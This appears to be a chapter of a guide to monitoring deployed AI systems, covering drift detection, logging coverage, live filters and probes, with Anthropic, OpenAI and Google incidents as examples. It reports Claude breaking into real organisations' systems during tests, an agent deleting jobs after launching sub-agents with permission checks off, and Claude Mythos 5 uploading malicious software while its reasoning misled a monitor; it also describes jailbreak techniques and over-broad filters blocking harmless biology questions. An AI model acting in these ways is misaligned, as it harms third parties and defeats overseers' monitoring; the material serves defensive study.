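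Suppose a misrouted answer was 20 percentage points more likely to be wrong. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.16 points, which a noisy test would miss. A user stuck on a wrong server would experience the full 20-point increase, while users on the right servers would notice nothing. This difference helps explain the contradictory complaints. Comparing error rates by server would reveal such a fault much sooner than tracking the overall average.

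Anthropic reversed the setting that caused the stray characters on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the routing fault began. It undid the third change model by model, then adopted a more exact but slightly slower way of choosing words. The routing fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September, and the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident resolved the next day. Anthropic also developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

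### A similar case in 2026

Some seven months after the first faults, users of Claude Code were complaining again. This time the servers and the API were working properly, and the faults lay in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers.
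- On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

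Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the word limits. Engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests only during the investigation, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where Anthropic's engineers might have seen it.

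Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic said that more of its staff would now use exactly the version that customers get. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the instructions, and would put riskier changes through a trial period and release them gradually. Anthropic's 2025 remedies had focused on the servers, and tests of the servers alone can't find a fault in the program that sends them requests.

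### Detecting drift

Checks tied to a release do not catch drift, such as when a vendor alters a model without changing its name. The operator detects drift by comparing the system's current behaviour with a baseline.

The simplest way is to run a fixed test set every day. Suppose the bank puts 200 questions to its chatbot each day and normally 5% of the answers fail, an average of ten a day. For a single comparison at the usual 5% significance level, the alarm threshold would be 16 failures. An unchanged chatbot reaches that threshold by chance on 4.4% of days. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with each daily check and reaches 74% over 30 days.

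A threshold of 20 failures allows for repeated checks and gives a false alarm about once a year, but it slows detection. If the true failure rate rises to 8%, the count reaches 20 on only 18% of days, so the alarm comes after five or six days on average. A cumulative-sum chart, a standard tool in factory quality control, can detect the rise sooner by adding up each day's excess over the normal level, so that several slightly bad days together trigger the alarm. These figures assume that failures occur independently. Before setting a threshold, the team should run the test for a few weeks on an unchanged chatbot to see how much the count varies.

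Another approach compares the probabilities from which a model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word). Some APIs reveal the highest of these. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" several times, ask for a one-token reply, and average the logarithm of each probability. They repeat this later and calculate the average difference between the two sets of results. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffle all the results into two random groups many times. They conclude that something has changed if only a small share of the shuffles, for example fewer than 5%, give a difference at least as large.

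In laboratory tests, the method often detected very small changes, such as removing about a thousandth of a model's weights. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method using multiple-choice questions. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 live models hourly for more than four months and found likely changes at several providers. At one provider, Fireworks, each model changed about twice a year.

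Repeated testing causes false alarms here as well. Testing 189 unchanged models once a day for 120 days at the 5% level would produce more than 1,100 of them. Dividing the 5% by the planned number of tests keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but makes small changes harder to detect. This kind of monitoring also can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, and only 23% of the models on one large marketplace provide the probabilities it needs. It works best as a cheap first check, with the full test set run when it detects a change.

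Neither method detects a change in what customers ask, but the bank can find one by comparing the mix of topics from month to month. Such changes also make it risky to judge an update by comparing the weeks before and after it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the rate of a typical misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied more during the life of one model than between successive models, although changes to the instructions may account for part of this. Comparing two random groups in the same weeks avoids the problem, because any change in season or news affects both.

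### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose that 0.10% of the bank's conversations are harmful and the team wants to know whether a new version has raised this to 0.15%. The usual formula for the number of conversations in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (80% power). With *p*₁ = 0.0010 and *p*₂ = 0.0015, *n* is about 78,000. The team would then expect about 78 harmful conversations in one group and 118 in the other.

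The number is so large because the harm is rare. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, also an increase by half, takes only about 680 conversations in each group.

The bank has 60,000 conversations a month. If it gave the new version to half its customers, it would need about two and a half months, during which those customers would be exposed to a possibly worse chatbot. If it gave the new version to 5%, it would have 3,000 conversations after a month. It would expect three harmful ones at the old rate and four or five at the higher rate. If it stopped the rollout on finding seven, it would stop 3.4% of rollouts by chance even when the harm rate hadn't changed, and it would notice a rise to 0.15% only 17% of the time. The harm rate would have to triple for the team to have about a four in five chance of noticing, assuming staff recognise every harmful conversation.

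A quiet month at 5% is therefore good evidence against a disaster but almost no evidence against a rise by half. The bank can still learn a lot about common events, such as handovers to staff, from a rollout this small. To check for rarer failures, it can replay tens of thousands of old conversations without exposing any customers. Estimating the rarest harms requires the methods described in a later section. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a 1% trial would have included five million people. That would have been enough to detect a small increase in flattery, but OpenAI had no measure of flattery.

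## Keeping a record of use without gaps

A team that discovers a failure late, as OpenAI did with its model's flattery, needs to know when the failure began and whom it affected. It can find out only if the system's software has kept a log, an automatic record of each request and what happened to it. Gaps in the log are dangerous because the team can mistake them for periods without problems.

### What to log

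Suppose the bank's chatbot tells a customer that a transfer costs €5 when it costs €15. The conversation shows the mistake but not its cause. The model may have used an outdated help page, or it may have had the right page and misinterpreted it. These faults need different fixes, so the bank logs each answer along with everything that went into it.

| Item in the log | Question it helps to answer |
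|---|---|
| Input and output in full | What did the customer ask, and what did the chatbot reply? |
| Time, account and route | Who else had the problem, and did they all use the same app? |
| Model version and server | Did the fault begin with an update, or only on certain machines? |
| Standing instructions | Which wording applied that day? |
| Retrieved documents | Did the model have the right information? |
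| Tool calls and their results | Did the chatbot really block the card, or only claim to? |
| Filter decisions and scores | Did the filter check this message, and how close did it come to blocking it? |

The bank stores a copy of each help page that the model read, because someone may have corrected the page by the time a customer complains. It also logs the filter's score for harmless messages, so an empty field means that the filter didn't run. An operator who records only alerts can't tell whether the filter found nothing or didn't run. Storage is rarely an obstacle for text. At 50 kilobytes each, the bank's 60,000 conversations take up about three gigabytes a month.

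The program that launches an agent should write the first log entry before the agent can do anything. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an incident involving an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record that could confirm this. Another commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), recommends adding a few lines to the launching program to record the task, settings and target files in a log that accepts new entries but no deletions.

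### Testing coverage

To test a log for gaps, the operator first lists every route a request can take to the model. The bank's list has the website, the phone app, a version for call-centre staff, the test environment, a platform where contractors rate answers, and an overnight program that summarises complaints. People tend to forget the routes that no customer sees, so it helps to check the list against invoices and access keys.

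The bank's list of failures already includes an hourly test message, but each route needs its own. Each test message carries a unique number and a harmless code phrase that the filter is set to flag. The operator then checks that the log shows the text with the filter's decision next to it, and that an alert has reached the staff who review alerts. The test has to use the same type of account and the same settings as real users on that route. Otherwise it may pass while their messages go unrecorded. Analysts later remove the numbered test messages from their statistics.

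A route may also lose only some of its records. If 1% disappear at random, hourly test messages have a 21% chance of revealing the loss within a day and more than a 99.9% chance within a month. Comparing totals can be faster. If the vendor bills the bank for 240,000 requests in a month and the log contains 228,000, then 5% of requests are missing from the log. This comparison can also reveal a route that nobody put on the list.

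Even when a log is complete, monitors may read only part of it. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors for internal use reads 25% of the consequential tool calls made by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involves tools. If the log has kept the requests that the monitor didn't read, staff can find the harmful ones in a later search.

### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

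AI companies pay people, often through outside firms, to talk with their models and rate the answers. On the platforms where Anthropic's contractors did this work, one setting disabled both a safeguard and the record that would have shown the safeguard was off. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed it on 14 August.

In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with blocking classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the classifiers protected no traffic on the contractor platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

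The cause was a configuration flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and the logging of the classifiers' results, so no flagged message reached a reviewer. The conversations were still saved, which made a later search possible.

Outside firms had vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that many of these firms could not have screened out even the less capable weapon-makers it worries about, and that such a person could probably have got a job with one of them. The company's previous risk report, from February 2026, had not considered the platforms. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

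An hourly test message would probably have revealed the fault on the first day, provided it came from a contractor's account, because the flag did not apply to ordinary customers' accounts. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* also recommends controlling logging separately from blocking. Staff who turn off blocking for an experiment would then still have a record of what the filter would have stopped.

The contractor firms were also the source of a second problem, which Anthropic discovered through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a kind of password that software uses to reach a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. A list of official access routes would not have included this one,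 but comparing each key's traffic with its owner's assigned work might have exposed it.

### What the later review can show

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent on the platforms during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content.

| Result of the review | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
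| From red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave in order to test it | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random sample of 30 red-team transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations contained information with both legitimate and harmful uses.

This makes widespread, blatant misuse unlikely. A single careful person is harder to rule out, because Sonnet 5 could flag only what it recognised. It would miss a dangerous conversation 10% of the time if its recall was 90%, and half the time if disguise lowered its recall to 50%. Anthropic could estimate the recall by checking how many known red-team attempts Sonnet 5 flagged, although a real attacker would probably be more discreet. Reading a random sample of unflagged messages would hardly help. If ten of 133 million exchanges were dangerous, a sample of 10,000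 would have less than a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

I worry most about the red-team transcripts. Red-team contractors had permission to ask about weapons, and Anthropic itself mentioned the role as a way for an attacker to get in. If five of the 378 transcripts were real attempts by people using the job as cover, a random sample of 30 would include at least one only about a third of the time. Reading the other 348 would be modest work for a company of Anthropic's size.

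Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It expects someone would need repeated help over weeks to make real progress towards a weapon. The blogger thezvi doubts this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, since an attacker may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, which a single conversation could supply. The short length of the conversations is therefore not very reassuring by itself. Anthropic also concluded that finding this gap made it more likely that there were similar ones it did not know about.

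### Searching old test runs

A good log also lets staff look for failures that nobody was monitoring for at the time. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records for similar cases.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search. The search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six runs had attacked the same organisation, so there were three incidents in total. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The earliest incident dated from April, so by the time of the search the evidence had been in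 the logs for about three months. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The delay is, according to thezvi, a reason to doubt that the company would notice a seriously misbehaving model.

The first search was also incomplete. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. A better detector would not have caught this incident, because it would not have received the transcripts. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. The same question is worth asking whenever a company says it has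 searched a large number of records.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for a closer reading. According to Anthropic, the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

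A low-cost first stage makes a search of this size affordable, but Claude never reviews the transcripts that stage discards. Finding four known incidents is also a modest test of the method. If the two stages together caught 70% of such incidents, they would still find all four 24% of the time, and the search's designers already knew what those four looked like. A harder test would be to hide, say, 100 varied examples among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

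The search result also did not rule out less serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Operators should store a model's reasoning and actions in separate log fields, so that a monitor can judge the actions alone. In the most worrying of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library while describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript, the monitor accepted that explanation and flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

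### How long to keep the record, and who may read it

How long an operator needs to keep logs depends on how long failures stay hidden. The January incident took about seven months to come to light, and the contractor gap lasted eleven months. If Anthropic had deleted everything after 30 days, its review of the contractor platforms could have covered only about the last month. Logs of test runs and contractors' paid work raise fewer privacy problems than logs of customers' conversations, so a company can more easily justify keeping them for years.

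Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and people can ask to see their data and, in many cases, have it erased. But the EU's AI Act requires logs of systems it classes as high-risk to be kept for at least six months.

The bank could keep full conversations for 30 days, flagged ones until staff close the case, and technical details without the conversation text for a year. Complaint handlers would see only the conversation in question. Safety reviewers would see flagged conversations with codes in place of names. Only a few investigators could match the codes to customers, after giving a written reason. Software would record each time someone opened a conversation, and a person outside the team would check those records.

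Outside researchers may also need some access. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) covers a pilot with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR.

### What privacy protections hide

Each of the usual protections leaves monitors with a different blind spot.

| Protection | What monitors can still do | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | Check each message as it passes | Patterns across requests; anything the filter missed |
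| Deletion after 30 days | Compare a month of requests; investigate recent complaints | Slow campaigns; the start of a fault that surfaces late |
| Aggregate analysis | Follow common topics and changes in use | Rare events; the exact answer that one customer received |
| Access only to reported conversations | Investigate complaints | Faults that nobody reports |

Anthropic's engineers ran into the last of these limits during the Claude faults of 2025.

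Under a zero-retention contract, the vendor doesn't store a customer's requests or the answers after processing them, so if a filter misses something, the vendor can't check the traffic again later with a better filter. Anthropic has decided that this is too risky for its most capable models. According to a notice quoted in lebovic's post *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It promises not to train new models on this data or use it for any non-safety purpose.

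Aggregate analysis lets a company study how people use a system without staff reading their conversations. Anthropic introduced a tool for this, Clio, in 2024. A model first summarises each conversation, for example by topic, and leaves out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and uses these to group the summaries. A model then writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and finally checks for descriptions that could identify someone. An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with mortgages, without seeing what any of them wrote.

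The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides rare harms. If the bank set it at 50 customers, a fault that misled 20 would not appear. A few dozen conversations about biological weapons might go unnoticed among 133 million exchanges. An operator who wants to catch rare harms therefore needs classifiers that check every conversation, even if analysts see only aggregates.

### The case against broad logging

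People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A log stores all this in one place, where thieves, curious employees or courts may obtain it. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case involving The New York Times. People who know about such orders may not ask for help they need.

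Companies also have secrets to protect. In the comments under lebovic's post, one user objected that "all traffic" from a coding agent amounts to a customer's entire codebase. The user also pointed out that Anthropic promises deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases", which could allow it to keep some data for much longer.

The best reply is that customers also benefit from retention. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests. It could not have done this under zero retention. Customers can keep their own logs, as banks usually must, but a vendor can't rely on customer logs to investigate an attacker who opened an account under a false name.

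This is a good argument for keeping customers' traffic for some weeks under strict access rules, but not for keeping everything indefinitely. The gaps and late discoveries that Anthropic reported in 2026 mostly involved contractors, tests and employees, and better logging there would not reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic says it aims to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, in a statement quoted by thezvi.

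Makers of open-weight models usually have no logs from copies that other people run. They can monitor the version on their own servers, but they learn about misuse elsewhere mainly from outside reports. Whoever runs a copy can remove both the filters and the logging. If the bank ran such a model on its own servers, it could keep a fuller record than most vendors would give it, including the model's internal activity. Only the bank would be able to notice if the logging stopped.

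## Screening conversations as they happen

Logs help an operator find harm after it has happened. A live filter checks a conversation in progress and can stop an answer before the user has read all of it. Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked this protection for eleven months because the filter was not running.

### How a live filter works

The top failure on the bank's list was a customer in debt mentioning suicide and getting an answer about overdraft fees. To catch such messages in time, the team has to decide what the filter reads, which messages it should flag, what score triggers a flag, and what happens after a message is flagged.

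The bank's input filter, which checks requests, is enough for the suicide case. Its output filter, which checks answers, can catch another customer's account number in the reply to an innocent question. But nobody can judge an answer such as "Yes, all of them at once" without the question, so some operators use a filter that reads both together. Filters can also screen files and search results. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company's filters check everything the model reads, so a document can trigger a flag even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

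To train a filter, developers need many labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic produces them from a written policy:

1. Staff write a list of permitted and forbidden content in plain language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The one on chemical weapons permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
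2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, so every example comes with a label.
3. Software multiplies the examples by rewording them, translating them and applying known methods of attack.
4. Developers add harmless requests from contractors and train a model to tell harmful text from harmless.

The permitted categories keep the filter from flagging a whole subject. When the policy changes, developers edit the list and generate new examples.

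Anthropic's output filter scores an answer after each token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold, so users can read along while the model writes. In one of Anthropic's tests, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, which at first made an attack look successful. Operators should therefore test the whole system, including whether a flag actually stops the text.

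Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harm but also causes more false alarms. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output filters and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the false alarm rate on ordinary multi-turn conversations to rise by at most half a percentage point.

The right threshold also depends on what follows a flag. If the score is a true probability of harm, the operator should flag a message when the score exceeds

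*F* / (*F* + *M*)

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Suppose the bank considers it 200 times as bad to miss a suicidal customer as to show a help line to someone who doesn't need it. The threshold is then 1/201, or about 0.5%. If a flag ended the conversation instead, a false alarm would do much more damage. With a miss only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 1/11, or about 9%. Scores are often poor probabilities, so the team first has to check them against labelled messages. Of the messages that score about 0.2, roughly a fifth should really be harmful.

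Blocking suits content that nobody should receive, but it leaves harmless users without an answer. Sending the request to a weaker model gives them one, and is safe as long as that model can't do the same harm. A warning lets the user continue, but an attacker also learns from it that the filter flagged the message. If a bank's customer is in distress, the system can show a help line and hand the conversation to staff, because a refusal could make things worse.

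### Word lists, classifiers, judges and probes

| Filter | Extra computing | Delay | Use of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Almost none | Too short to notice | None |
| Small classifier: a separate model trained for this task | Moderate | Short; it can score an answer as the model writes it | Good on cases like those in its training data |
| Model judge: a general language model with written instructions | High | Longest | Usually best on unfamiliar cases |
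| Probe: a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity | Almost none | Almost none | Draws on the model's own processing of the conversation, but can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text |

A word list containing "kill" would flag a customer who wants to kill a standing order and miss one who writes "I don't want to wake up tomorrow". Word lists work well for fixed strings, such as the code phrase in the bank's hourly test message. A model judge is the easiest to change, because the operator only has to edit its instructions. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of the service.

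Probes are cheap because they reuse work that the model has already done. For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A simple probe turns these into a score:

score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that developers fit to labelled examples, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on one open-weight model would need about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate language model would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

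A probe's weights work with only one model, so developers have to train a new probe for each new version. Running a probe also requires access to the model's activations, so a bank that uses a model through an API must usually rely on the vendor's probes or add its own classifier.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its filter has a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A second filter, with a recall of 90% and the same false-positive rate, checks everything the first one flagged.

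| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first filter | 780 | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| Flagged by both filters | 702 | 1,000 | 41% |

With the first filter alone, more than 99 of every 100 flags are false. The second filter raises precision from 0.8% to 41%, although it checks only about 1% of the traffic. Total recall falls to 0.78 × 0.90, or 70%. The 220 harmful conversations that the first filter missed never reach the second, so operators usually set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage.

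The 78% and 1% figures come from *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Fable 5 assessed each conversation after replying. Both figures measure agreement with a stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. If that classifier found only 80% of harmful conversations and Claude also missed the other 20%, the true recall would be 62%.

The table's figures also depend on the two filters making independent mistakes, meaning that a harmless conversation wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other harmless conversation to be flagged by the second. This is often untrue, since a nurse who asks about lethal doses may trigger any filter. If the second filter wrongly flagged 10% of the false alarms it received, about 10,000 would remain and precision would be only 6.6%. If both filters wrongly flagged the same conversations,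 the second would remove no false alarms and precision would stay below 1%.

Recall depends much less than precision on whether the two filters make independent errors. The second filter would miss 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations if it read them all. Total recall would stay at 78% if the first filter had already missed those 100, and would fall to 68% if the first filter had caught all 100. A team can estimate its real precision by having staff read a few hundred conversations that both filters flagged.

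A small operator may not need a second filter. At the same rates, the bank's 60,000 conversations a month would contain six harmful ones and produce about 600 false alarms, or 20 a day, which two staff could read.

### Anthropic's filters in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, offering rewards of up to $15,000. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model answer nearly every forbidden question in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. But Sharma and colleagues report that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product.

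A later version needed 23.7% more computing and raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. That increase is imprecise, since it represents 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations and is compatible with a true increase of about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The later version blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, it covered only chemical weapons, and the 3,000 hours of human attacks had targeted the prototype. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's broader policy, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

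According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers. Further tests exposed two general weaknesses. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer to look harmless when read without the question.

The 2026 version therefore checks questions and answers together, in two stages. A probe scores every exchange while the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the system also runs a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). The probe can't refuse anything by itself, so a false alarm at this stage uses a little extra computing and the user doesn't notice it.

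Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background of live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and Anthropic says the whole system needs roughly 1% more computing. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic for refusal, but most of those refusals may be wrong. In 10 million exchanges, 0.05% is 5,000. If 1,000 of the 10 million were harmful and the system caught them all, 4,000 of the 5,000 refusals would be of harmless exchanges.

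Anthropic says the new system's refusal rate is an 87% drop from 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues report that the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Computing use fell much more, to 3.5% of the old system's.

The probe and the classifier work well together partly because they make different mistakes. On a collection of attacks, their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did, which is encouraging for recall. Precision depends on whether they also make different mistakes on harmless conversations, which can't be tested with attacks alone.

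Attackers found one serious weakness in the new system in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old one. The rate per attempt fell by almost three quarters, but if the two systems were equally robust, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. No attacker found a universal jailbreak.

The number of hours people have spent attacking a filter is also becoming a weaker measure of its safety. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated attack system had matched or beaten the best human submission on all eight test questions, against each of three generations of its biological filters. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had lasted weeks to months. A filter that withstands months of human attacks may therefore fail within days against an attacker with a similar tool.

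### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since used the findings to add such probes to Gemini. Such requests are hard to filter because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The probes in the study read only the input.

The researchers chose thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic at 50, a missed attack at 5 and a false alarm on a harmless security question at 2. A false alarm on ordinary traffic therefore counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and the weights allow many more false alarms for security professionals.

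| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary coding request | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 6.7% | 14% |
| Misses a short attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack inside a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses an attack that builds up over several turns | 26% | 14% |
| Misses an attack that a model has disguised as a story | 42% | 21% |

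The probe was about as good as the judge overall and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Its false-positive rate was nearly ten times as high for security questions as for ordinary coding. An operator who publishes only an average rate can therefore hide a much higher rate for people in one profession.

Combining the probe and the judge worked better than using either alone. Google's probe classifies clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, and passes only the uncertain ones to the judge. When about 8% of requests went to the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the filter.

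### Long conversations and other languages

A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, so a short harmful request in a long text barely affects the average. If 50 harmful tokens score +10 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is still almost exactly −1. In Google's tests, a probe of this kind missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of those inside very long prompts.

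The probe in the table scores a text by its highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. But a longer text has more chances to produce a false peak. Another of Google's peak-based designs missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost. Operators should therefore test a filter on texts as long as those their customers send.

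Conversations with many turns are also difficult to screen because each message may look harmless by itself. A filter that reads only the latest message can't detect a gradual change of direction, but rereading the whole conversation at each turn takes much more computation. Over 20 turns of equal length, a judge would process 210 turns of text instead of 20, unless it could reuse its earlier work. A probe avoids this extra computation, but the table shows that it still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks.

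Filters are also likely to miss more in languages that are rare in their training data. Sharma and colleagues included translations in both their training data and their test attacks, which should help, but translated examples may lack the slang or indirect phrases people use to talk about suicide in their own language.

Overall recall can hide poor detection in a less common language. If 95% of harmful messages are in English, where recall is 80%, and 5% are in a language where recall is 40%, overall recall is still 78%. The gap matters because attackers can choose the weaker language and customers in distress will probably write in their own. The bank should have native speakers write test messages in each language its customers use. With 100 harmful messages per language, it could measure a recall of about 80% to within roughly eight percentage points.

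### Claude Fable 5 and the question about protein

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually strict filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic said that flagged requests would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, and that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a test the day after the release in which the filter sent even the question "What is protein?" to the weaker model. The same question got a normal answer a day later.

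Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology when it launched Fable 5. It believed that the model could give real help to people developing biological weapons, and that skilled attackers could make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

A broad filter also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks on purpose. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only this margin, and needs a much stronger method to reach dangerous material. But the strict filters limited what users could do. In Anthropic's tests of hacking skills, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the filters kept diverting the requests.

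The filters mostly affected harmless users. If 5% of sessions triggered a filter and 1 in 10,000 was harmful, at least 499 of every 500 diverted sessions would be harmless. Biologists and security specialists would be diverted far more often than other users. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

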